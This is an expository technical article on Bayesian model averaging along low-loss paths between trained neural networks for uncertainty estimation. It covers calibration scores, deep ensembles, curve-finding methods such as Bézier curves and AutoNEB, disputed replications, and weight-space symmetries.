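# Bayesian model averaging along low-loss paths between neural networks, and its use for uncertainty estimation

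## Predictive uncertainty and the Bayesian model average

Bayesian model averaging along low-loss paths is a technique for estimating how much to trust a neural network's predictions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit the function's outputs to a set of examples, and the training loss measures the remaining misfit. Two training runs of the same network from different random starting weights will produce quite different weights but usually similarly low loss. The two sets of weights can usually be connected by a low-loss path, a continuous curve through the space of weights along which the loss stays low. Every point on the path gives the weights of a working network. The technique averages the predictions of many of these networks to approximate Bayesian inference. The hope is that the networks will disagree on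 exactly those inputs where the training data don't settle the answer.

### Overconfidence and its sources

A classifier is a network that assigns inputs to classes. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People naturally read these numbers as probabilities, but they may be poor estimates. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks are typically overconfident. The highest softmax output of an image classifier tends to be much larger than the real probability of that class. Wilson and Izmailov attribute this overconfidence to keeping a single network. Many weight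 settings fit the training data about equally well, and keeping only one discards the information about where their predictions differ.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves. A handwritten digit may be so smudged that it could be a 1 or a 7, and more training digits will not settle which. A photograph of an animal that never appeared in the training set causes epistemic uncertainty, because training on examples of that animal would help. A single classifier can return 50/50 in both cases, so its output does not distinguish them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it receives. A sharper scan, for instance,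 might make the smudged digit legible.

Reliance on a single network probably doesn't explain all overconfidence. Dividing a classifier's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, calibrates it well on familiar inputs with little computation and no second model. But the rescaling is the same for every input. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that it adds no information about what the model has not learned, so a rescaled network can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change. The Bayesian approach is meant to address this problem.

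### The model average

Bayesian inference keeps every weight setting and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w that one chooses before seeing the data, commonly a broad Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) centred on zero. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product, rescaled to a total of one, is the posterior p(w|D). To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

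p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The Bayesian model average is the average of the predictions from different weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. Suppose only two settings have any posterior probability, half each. On an ordinary photograph, both give "cat" a probability of 0.95, and so does the average. On an unusual photograph, the first gives 0.95 and the second 0.15, so the average falls to 0.55, even though either network alone would have given a confident answer. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows towards one setting, and the uncertainty caused by their disagreement disappears.

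For a deep network nobody can work out the integral exactly. The output depends on the weights through layer upon layer of nonlinear functions, so no closed formula exists. A grid is hopeless too: ten trial values for each of a million weights make 10^1,000,000 combinations. What remains is an estimate from M weight settings w₁, …, w_M drawn from the posterior:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x,wₘ)

The sum is easy to compute, but drawing the weight settings is hard because the posterior spreads over millions of dimensions and has many modes, which are well-trained settings with low training loss. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior accurately for a 20-layer network, using 512 specialised processors. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each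 sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass over the whole training set. They ran the sampler three times, drawing 290 samples per run and discarding the first 50. The three runs took as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes over the data) of ordinary training. Even then, they could not be certain that the sampler had found all the important regions.

The goal is to estimate the integral, which can be done well without approximating the whole posterior accurately. Wilson and Izmailov argue that if two weight settings give nearly the same predictions, the second contributes little to the average, however probable it is. A handful of settings that predict differently could give a better estimate than thousands that predict nearly the same thing.

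### The standard approximations

The Laplace approximation takes one trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. The full curvature matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so practitioners simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. This doubles the number of trainable parameters.

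Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves dropout on at prediction time and averages the predictions from many passes, which vary from pass to pass. This requires no extra training. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 how to interpret the method as variational inference with an unusual family of distributions.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also needs only one training run. It continues stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, after reaching a good solution, records the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian to them.

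These four methods all stay near one mode, though a variant, MultiSWAG, combines SWAG fits from several modes. Gillis and Trappenberg, following an analysis by Fort and colleagues, attribute the methods' weak performance against ensembles to this restriction. Networks near the same mode make similar predictions, so averaging them misses the disagreement between qualitatively different solutions.

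Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws posterior samples by a guided random walk that, given unlimited time, visits each region in proportion to its probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the version used for the 60 million epochs, makes long moves guided by gradients over the full training set. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses small batches of data plus added noise, which needs far less computation but introduces bias. MCMC can in principle reach several modes, though a single run is very unlikely to jump between isolated ones. Izmailov and colleagues nonetheless found that predictions from one long HMC run varied nearly as much as those from several runs pooled. They took this as evidence that the posterior contains connected regions of networks that predict differently, which is the premise of averaging along a path.

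HMC deserves to be the reference method, but a short or stuck run can give misleading results. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted small networks to 500 noisy points on a one-dimensional curve. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than variational inference as they widened the network, but it understated its uncertainty much more. They suspect that the chain explored too little of the posterior.

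A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. It averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained from different random initial weights. The computation needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks. The networks usually end up in different modes, but the ensemble uses only one point in each mode and leaves out the region around it.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

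Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method. Wilson and Izmailov dispute that label because an ensemble's prediction has the same form as the sampling estimate above, with the trained networks in place of posterior samples. The ensemble approximates the posterior with equally weighted point masses, one per member. Ordinary training uses only one, so adding more should improve the approximation. They add that an ensemble behaves like the model average as data accumulate, because every member fits the same architecture to the same data and so all members converge on one explanation. Some other ensembling methods, which combine models to express something no single member could, do not converge in this way.

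Their evidence is a small regression problem on which 200 HMC chains gave a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to it. Variational inference was badly overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples did not help. Izmailov and colleagues later ran the comparison on CIFAR-10. They measured how often each method's top class matched HMC's, and the total variation between their class probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences), averaged over the test images.

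| Method | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC run against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The results support the narrower claim that the ensemble is closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference around one mode. But the ensemble is no closer than MCMC that takes little compute, and a more elaborate MCMC scheme with a cyclical learning rate did better than both, at 92.7% and 0.099.

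One objection to treating a deep ensemble as a Bayesian model average is that nothing in its training makes the members samples from the posterior. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove that, under idealised training, the probability that a member ends in a given minimum of the loss equals the share of random initial weights from which gradient descent leads there. Suppose the posterior has two modes, one holding 90% of the probability, and half of all starting points lead to each. On average, half the members will end in each mode, however many are trained, so the ensemble's average will be wrong. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Their proof assumes that the minima are countably many separate points. Real networks violate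 this assumption, as low-loss paths suggest, but Wild and colleagues maintain that the ensemble would still depend on the distribution of starting weights.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, had already proposed a repair. In a plain ensemble each member climbs the posterior by itself. They add a second term to the update, so that member i moves in the direction

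∇ log p(wᵢ|D) − [Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ,wⱼ)] / [Σⱼ k(wᵢ,wⱼ)]

where k is large when two members are close together and the gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The added term pushes members apart. With infinitely many of them, the collection converges to the true posterior. Wild and colleagues obtain comparable guarantees by adding noise, with or without repulsion.

These guarantees have made little difference in practice. On eight regression data sets, Wild and colleagues found no consistent winner between plain ensembles and their two corrected versions. Real ensembles have far fewer members than the loss has modes, so each member ends up in its own mode and stays there. They illustrated this with a toy loss with 2,000 minima, where 16 of 20 members were alone in their minimum and noise or repulsion hardly moved them.

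*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) later gave a different argument that deep ensembles are Bayesian, in which the prior is chosen to make the data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their mass on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. Those settings all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A deep ensemble that has reached the maximum is then an exact average over a posterior. This does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who hold the prior fixed. But the result shows rather little, because the argument works just as well for an ensemble of one and so cannot explain why five networks are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also concede that such priors may be too strong, since they make the inference trivial.

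Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian is still disputed. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the deep ensemble as "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method". Much of the disagreement is over what "Bayesian" means. Plain ensembles don't qualify if the method has to sample the posterior, but they do fairly well if the criterion is how closely it approximates the Bayesian model average.

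Neither sense determines which method predicts best, because a richer description of the posterior need not improve predictions. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) replaced the point mass at each ensemble member with a SWAG or Laplace distribution and tested the result on image, text and molecular data. This helped for a single network. With 10 or 20 members, plain ensembles ranked best on average in both log-likelihood and calibration on data like the training data, though the enriched ensembles did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of input. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that make predictions from tables of data. In a comparison with methods that sample around a mode, using equal compute for prediction, a plain ensemble achieved most of the attainable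 gain.

### Scoring probabilistic predictions

Such comparisons depend on the score used. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the true answer, averaged over the test cases. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same quantity with the opposite sign. The Brier score is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the test cases. Lower is better.

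Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Take the log-likelihood with two classes. If the true probability of a cat is q and the model assigns it probability p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives p = q.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The result depends on the choice of groups, because an overconfident group and an underconfident one can cancel out when merged.

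In a hypothetical example, three classifiers label the same ten photographs, six of cats and four of dogs. The moderate classifier has 90% confidence on five photographs and labels all five correctly. It has 70% confidence on the other five and labels four correctly. The extreme classifier gives the same ten labels, each with 99% confidence. The constant classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 60% for every photograph.

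For the moderate classifier, the log-likelihood is (5 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.7 + ln 0.3)/10 = −0.316. Each correct answer at 90% adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the Brier sum, each correct answer at 70% adds 0.18, and the single error adds 0.98. The Brier score is therefore (0.10 + 0.72 + 0.98)/10 = 0.180. Accuracy is 100% in the group with 90% confidence and 80% in the group with 70% confidence. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is also 0.10.

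| Classifier | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | −0.316 | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| Extreme | 90% | −0.470 | 0.196 | 0.09 |
| Constant | 60% | −0.673 | 0.480 | 0.00 |

The extreme classifier scores slightly better than the moderate one on ECE but worse on log-likelihood, where almost all of its penalty comes from one photograph that it misclassified with 99% confidence. It also scores worse on the Brier score, but by a smaller margin, because the penalty for a single case cannot exceed 2.

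The constant classifier has a perfect ECE because its confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time. But that confidence is useless for deciding which photographs to check by hand, because it is the same for all of them and would still be 60% for a picture of a lorry.

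## How a low-loss path between trained networks is found

Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, end up with different final weights, w₁ and w₂. The simplest path between them is the straight line (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, with t going from 0 to 1. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured test error along this line for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, both using the 16-layer image classifier VGG-16. The classifier mislabelled about 7% of the test images at either end of the line and 90% in the middle, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes.

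Such a rise between two trained networks is called a loss barrier. Garipov and colleagues avoided it by joining the same two networks with a curve that has a single bend, and the test error stayed below 7.3% along the whole curve. In the same year, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reported paths of nearly constant loss in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from chemistry. Both groups concluded that trained networks lie in connected regions of low loss, not in the isolated valleys that a loss barrier suggests. Low training loss means high likelihood, so the networks on such a path are plausible candidates for a Bayesian model average.

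### Training a curve between two fixed networks

The procedure of Garipov and colleagues keeps the two trained networks fixed and adjusts only the bend, θ. The bend is itself a complete set of weights, with as many numbers as w₁ or w₂. The path φ(t) can have either of two shapes. A polygonal chain consists of two straight segments that meet at θ:

φ(t) = 2[tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁] for 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5

φ(t) = 2[(t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ] for 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1

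A quadratic Bézier curve is smooth, and θ pulls the curve towards itself without lying on it:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Training then works much like the training of a single network:

1. Place θ at the midpoint of the straight line between w₁ and w₂.
2. Draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the weights φ(t).
3. Run a small batch of training data through the network with those weights, and compute the gradient of its loss, ∇L(φ(t)).
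4. Multiply the gradient by the share of θ in φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new t and a new batch until the loss stops falling.

The coefficient of the bend point θ is 0.5 at the middle of the Bézier curve, 0.18 at t = 0.1 and zero at the ends. The networks near the middle, where the barrier was, therefore have the most influence on the position of θ.

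These steps minimise the average loss over t, ∫ L(φ(t)) dt. A more natural target might be the average over arc length, which counts each stretch of the path in proportion to its length in weight space:

∫ L(φ(t)) ‖φ′(t)‖ dt / ∫ ‖φ′(t)‖ dt

The two averages differ when the speed along the curve varies with t. Suppose a chain has one segment of length 1 with an average loss of 0.1, and another of length 3 with an average loss of 0.3. Sampling t uniformly weights the two segments equally, so the average loss is 0.20. The average over arc length is 0.25, because the higher-loss segment makes up three quarters of the path.

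Garipov and colleagues nevertheless chose the average over t, because the average over the curve's length is hard to minimise. Moving the bend changes both the losses along the curve and how much each part of the curve should count, so the gradient at one randomly drawn point no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole average. They found the calculation intractable for Bézier curves and less stable for chains.

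Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, avoided this difficulty by still drawing t uniformly but multiplying each sampled loss by the curve's speed at that point, ‖φ′(t)‖, divided by the curve's total length. This gives the average loss over the curve's length, though the length must be recomputed at every step. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, minimising this average instead of the plain average over t made hardly any difference to log-likelihood or accuracy. Garipov and colleagues had already measured both averages on their finished curves and found them nearly equal, so the plain average over t seems good enough.

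The extra work per step is small. φ(t) is a weighted sum of three sets of weights, and an epoch of curve training usually took less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training. Most of the added computation comes from training the two endpoint networks first.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs using their mean and standard deviation. During ordinary training, a network accumulates running averages of these statistics for use in prediction. A network picked from the middle of a path has no running averages, and mixing those of the two endpoints doesn't work because the outputs of a layer deep in the network are not a linear function of the weights. Garipov and colleagues therefore computed the statistics with one more pass over the training data for each network they wanted to use, so an average of 50 networks needs 50 extra passes.

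The resulting path is one of many. Garipov and colleagues used different random seeds to train two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. The bends in both chains started at the same midpoint but ended 29.6 apart, compared with a distance of 50 between the endpoints.

### How low the loss stays

Garipov and colleagues repeated the comparison on residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcut connections that skip layers, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the highest test error along each path.

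| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bézier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The detours are fairly short. On CIFAR-10, the Bézier curves were 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as the straight line. The only poor result was the chain between Wide ResNets, where the test error more than doubled at the worst point. The training loss on that chain never exceeded 0.037, about the same as at the endpoints, so a low training loss along a path does not guarantee equally good predictions on new data.

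Draxler and colleagues looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. This is a stricter target than a low average loss, because a path with a low average can still include a short, steep rise. Their algorithm, AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), comes from the study of how molecules change from one stable arrangement to another. It starts with a few points on the straight line between the two networks and moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the path. Otherwise, the points would slide along the path towards the two ends and leave the barrier unexamined. The algorithm keeps the points evenly spaced and adds new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours rises well above the level expected from the neighbours' own losses.

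In one experiment, paths connected ten trained networks of each design. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest points of the paths, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. The loss rose more on CIFAR-100, from 0.043 to 0.298 for ResNet-56. Even so, the average rise in test error for the deep networks was at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

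Barriers generally shrank as the networks grew. In networks with one convolutional layer, the gap between the trained networks and the peak of the path fell from 0.095 with 12 channels to 0.058 with 96. With two layers of 48 channels, it was 0.016. Garipov and colleagues saw the same trend when they widened a network, and the Bézier curve between the trained networks also became shorter relative to the straight line between them.

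Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes low-loss paths possible, and illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network needs two hidden neurons, A and B. Swapping their roles gives a different weight setting that computes the same function, but somewhere along any continuous path between the two settings, the network misclassifies at least one input. Adding a spare neuron, C, allows the swap to happen while the output stays correct. C first takes over B's role, so B can change without affecting the output. B then takes over A's role, A takes over B's old role from C, and C is unused again.

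The networks on a low-loss path can all make the same predictions, in which case averaging their predictions gains nothing. Low loss along a path therefore doesn't guarantee that its networks disagree, although Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of an endpoint and a network partway along a curve reduced the test error.

### Disputed replications

Some later attempts to repeat the 2018 results failed. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, examined the code that Garipov and colleagues had released. Its training script sets the random seed to 1 by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks that started from the same weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared them layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that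 point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, whereas those for two networks with different seeds were all below 0.08. When they used the code to connect the pair with different seeds, the highest training loss on the curve exceeded 1.15.

The faulty default can mislead anyone who uses the script, but it does not show that the published curves joined networks that were already close together. The script uses PyTorch, while Garipov and colleagues state that they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, with endpoints from different random initialisations. The failed run is stronger evidence against the method, but it involved only one pair of networks, and a more recent experiment succeeded. In *SAM-on-the-Curve*, Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a Bézier curve with two adjustable points between two ResNet-18 networks that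 they describe as independently trained. The endpoints had test accuracies of 91.7% and 92.4%, and accuracy stayed above 90% along the whole curve.

AutoNEB also did badly when Tian and colleagues ran the original code four times on ResNet-20. The highest loss on each path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with a published average of 0.032. Selection may explain part of the gap. When a direct path between two networks was poor, Draxler and colleagues replaced it with a detour through other networks in their set of ten, so their average leaves out the worst single runs. But even in the best rerun, the highest loss was 16 times the published average, which is a lot for selection alone to explain.

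Tian and colleagues propose a slower method that moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time. Mixing two independent sets of weights reduces their variance, by half if the mixture is equal, so after each small move the algorithm rescales the weights to their original variance. It then trains the network briefly until its loss is low again. In at least ten repetitions with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training loss always stayed below 0.1, and with more tuning they kept it below 0.006 on one path. The method also connected networks of several newer designs, including a small transformer.

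However, finding a path this way takes a lot of computation. The ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, and at least as much computation as 3,584 epochs of training, while each endpoint had needed only 30 epochs. The test loss also rose along the path. The result is a sequence of thousands of weight settings, whereas a one-bend curve needs only three.

Together, these experiments give stronger evidence that low-loss paths exist between independently trained networks than that one can reliably be found with a single bend.

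### Letting the whole curve move

Dold and colleagues avoid the problem of connecting two given networks by not fixing the endpoints at all. Their curve is a Bézier curve with K + 1 control points, θ₀ to θ_K, each a complete set of weights:

b(t) = Σₖ ωₖ(t)θₖ, with ωₖ(t) = [K! / (k!(K − k)!)] (1 − t)^(K−k) t^k

With K = 2 this is the quadratic curve above, except that θ₀ and θ₂ replace the fixed networks. All the control points start at random values and train together. At each step the algorithm draws one t, computes one gradient at b(t), and updates each control point using that gradient multiplied by ωₖ(t). Training stops when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. This method doesn't need endpoints trained in advance or changes to the network's layers, but it requires storing K + 1 sets of weights.

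A curve trained in this way provides a continuous family of working networks, which is all that averaging requires, though it doesn't establish whether two separately trained networks are connected.

A free curve could in principle collapse to a single point, because if one weight setting has the lowest loss, the average loss along the curve is smallest when every control point sits there. Dold and colleagues explain why this does not normally happen by comparing the curve to a polymer, a long molecule of linked units that heat keeps in random motion. In training, the noise from small random batches corresponds to the heat. The loss pulls the control points towards low-loss weights, while the noise spreads them out, because far more arrangements are spread out than bunched together.

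To study the noise alone, they imagine a region where the loss is perfectly flat and replace the gradient with random numbers:

θₖ ← θₖ + η ωₖ(t) ε

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the D weights. The case of three control points is easy to work out. The two ends receive shares of (1 − t)² and t², so the difference between them changes by η(2t − 1)ε at each step. The average of (2t − 1)² over all t is 1/3. Since the steps are independent, their expected squares add up, and if the ends start together, their typical distance after n steps is

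ησ√(nD/3)

The distance grows with the square root of the number of steps n, so training four times as long doubles it. For larger K, Dold and colleagues derive a distance proportional to ησ√(nD/(K + 1)), and the total length of the chain of control points also grows with √n.

Real training partly followed this pattern. On small networks fitted to artificial data, the loss levelled off after about 500 epochs. From about 2,000 epochs, the length of the curve and the distance between its ends grew with the square root of training time. Training became unstable at around 100,000 epochs, well after early stopping on held-out data would have ended it. The length and distance did not depend on the number of weights and control points as predicted, which Dold and colleagues attribute to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

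Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which pulls all the weights towards zero and so pulls the control points towards one another. With λ = 0.1, this restricted the curve's growth, and Dold and colleagues report that in extreme cases weight decay makes the curve collapse. The length of a free curve therefore depends on training time and settings as well as on the shape of the low-loss region, so a long curve is not in itself evidence that a wide range of models fit the data.

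### Flatter paths

A path can have low loss and still run along a narrow channel where the loss rises steeply on either side. Calatrava and colleagues try to avoid such channels by applying sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique for training single networks, to the whole curve. In place of the loss at each point, they minimise the worst loss within a small distance ρ of it:

∫ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L(φ(t) + ε) dt

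Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so the algorithm approximates it. For each sampled t, it computes the gradient at φ(t), takes a step of length ρ uphill, and computes the gradient again. It then uses this second gradient to move the control points.

On ResNet-18, the largest rise in loss within distance ρ of the midpoint fell from 0.69 for an ordinary curve to 0.36, and the average loss along the path fell from 0.244 to 0.197. Midpoint accuracy barely changed on ordinary photographs (92.3% against 92.1%) but rose by up to 6 percentage points on heavily blurred ones.

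The method was less successful with a small vision transformer, an image classifier built on the attention mechanism used in language models. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 87% at the endpoints but only 77.3% at the midpoint of the flatter path, little better than the 76.4% on an ordinary curve. Calatrava and colleagues suspect that the two transformers had learned similar attention components in a different order, but did not test this. Training the flatter path took 5.6 times as long per epoch as training an ordinary curve. The study used only one pair of endpoints for each design, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

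### Paths between other kinds of model

Researchers have also extended path finding from curves to simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and applied it to language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. Others have recently investigated whether low-loss paths exist between networks that are not classifiers.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected a pair of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and a pair of contrastive models, which learn to match photographs with captions. They adapted the layer-by-layer method of Tian and colleagues. For the diffusion models, they moved layers from the outermost to the innermost, keeping together those that handle images at the same resolution. For the contrastive models, they alternated between the image and text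 parts. They also used Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, which often failed to bring the loss back down after a move.

Yao and colleagues built only one path for each kind of model. The highest training loss on the path was about 0.03 for the diffusion models and 0.09 for the contrastive ones, compared with 0.17 and 6.69 for AutoNEB. The new paths took 59 and 77 hours to build on a single graphics processor.

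Drawing a new t at every step is not always practical. *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026) studies neural quantum states, which are networks that represent the state of a quantum system. Each network is trained on samples that a Markov chain draws from the network's own distribution. Jumping to a new t would change that distribution, and the chain would have to run for a long time to adjust before its samples were usable. The study therefore adapts AutoNEB, whose points move gradually.

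In the diffusion models, networks between the endpoints of the path generally produced worse images than the endpoints did, although their training loss was about the same. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks from the path, including the endpoints. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

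## Do the networks along a path make different predictions?

Low loss limits how often and how badly a network is wrong, but not which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of 10,000 test images correctly. They may fail on the same 1,000 images or on two separate sets of 1,000, and their loss can be the same either way. Averaging their predictions helps much more if they fail on different images. The distance between two networks in weight space isn't enough to tell whether their predictions differ either, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

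### Different weights, same function

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. A hidden unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes v · max(0, wx + b) to the next layer. For any positive number λ,

(v/λ) · max(0, λwx + λb) = v · max(0, wx + b)

Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 therefore leaves the output unchanged. The scaling factor λ can vary continuously, so rescaling gives a path along which the likelihood is constant. Every network on this path computes the same function, so averaging their predictions gives the same result as using any one of them.

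Two hidden units in the same layer can also swap all their incoming and outgoing weights and their biases without changing the sum that the next layer receives. A layer of 16 units has 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ orderings, so a network with three such layers has about 9 × 10³⁹ equivalent weight settings.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, work out how these symmetries shape the posterior. Reordering units changes neither the likelihood nor the usual Gaussian prior, so the posterior consists of equally probable permuted copies. Rescaling does change the prior, which favours small weights. For a unit with w = 2, v = 3 and no bias, the sum of squared weights is 13. Rescaling with λ = 10 raises it to about 400, and its minimum is 12, where the two weights are equal. The posterior therefore favours balanced versions of the same function,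 though training doesn't necessarily find them. Laurent and colleagues trained small networks of 392 weights with weight decay, and all of them ended up with larger weights than they needed to compute the same function. The effect of weight decay towards smaller equivalent weights was much weaker than the noise of training.

Including permuted copies of a network doesn't change the exact Bayesian model average, because the copies all have the same probability and make the same predictions. They do matter when the average is estimated from only a few networks, because five permuted copies provide no more information than one network.

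Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, took an ensemble of five networks and reordered the units in four of them to align their weights with those of the first. This moved the four networks in weight space so that a straight line from each to the first no longer crossed a loss barrier, but it did not change the ensemble's predictions.

Garipov and colleagues construct a "trivial" curve connecting any two ReLU networks without batch normalisation. It runs from one network to the origin, where all weights are zero, and then to the other network. On each half, t measures the position between the origin (t = 0) and the trained network (t = 1). In layer i of n, the weights Wᵢ become tWᵢ and the biases bᵢ become tⁱbᵢ. This multiplies the layer's output by tⁱ and the final scores by tⁿ. In a network with three layers, t = 0.5 divides the scores by 8. If two classes had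 scores 4 apart, the gap shrinks to 0.5, and the confidence in the higher one falls from 98% to 62%. The higher score stays higher for every t above 0, so the predicted label doesn't change within each half.

The accuracy is therefore constant on each half of the curve, except at the origin, where all classes tie. With ten classes, the training loss rises steeply to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 at the origin, so the curve is not a low-loss path. But it does show that constant accuracy is poor evidence of varied predictions, since the networks along the curve produce only two different sets of labels.

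Low loss all the way along a path is not enough either. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, analyse linear networks, which have no ReLUs and simply multiply the input X by a series of square matrices W₁, …, W_l. If X and the target Y are both invertible, zero loss requires

W_l ⋯ W₁ = YX⁻¹

Infinitely many weight settings satisfy this equation, and all of them compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues prove that these settings form 2^(l−1) separate connected regions. If each layer has at least two units, reordering the units can move a network into any other region. Such a network therefore has many low-loss paths, but averaging along them doesn't change its predictions. In real networks, the training examples don't determine the function on other inputs, so networks with low loss can make different predictions there.

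### Keeping permuted copies off a path

A low-loss path can also join two copies of the same network with its units reordered, as in the "exclusive or" network whose spare neuron let two others swap roles. Dold and colleagues prove that sorting the units by bias prevents this on their free Bézier curves. Suppose a layer has two units, with biases (0.1, 0.5) at one control point and (0.2, 0.9) at another. Every network on the curve is a nonnegative weighted average of the control points, so it also has the smaller bias first. A copy with the units swapped would have the larger bias first, so it cannot lie on the curve.

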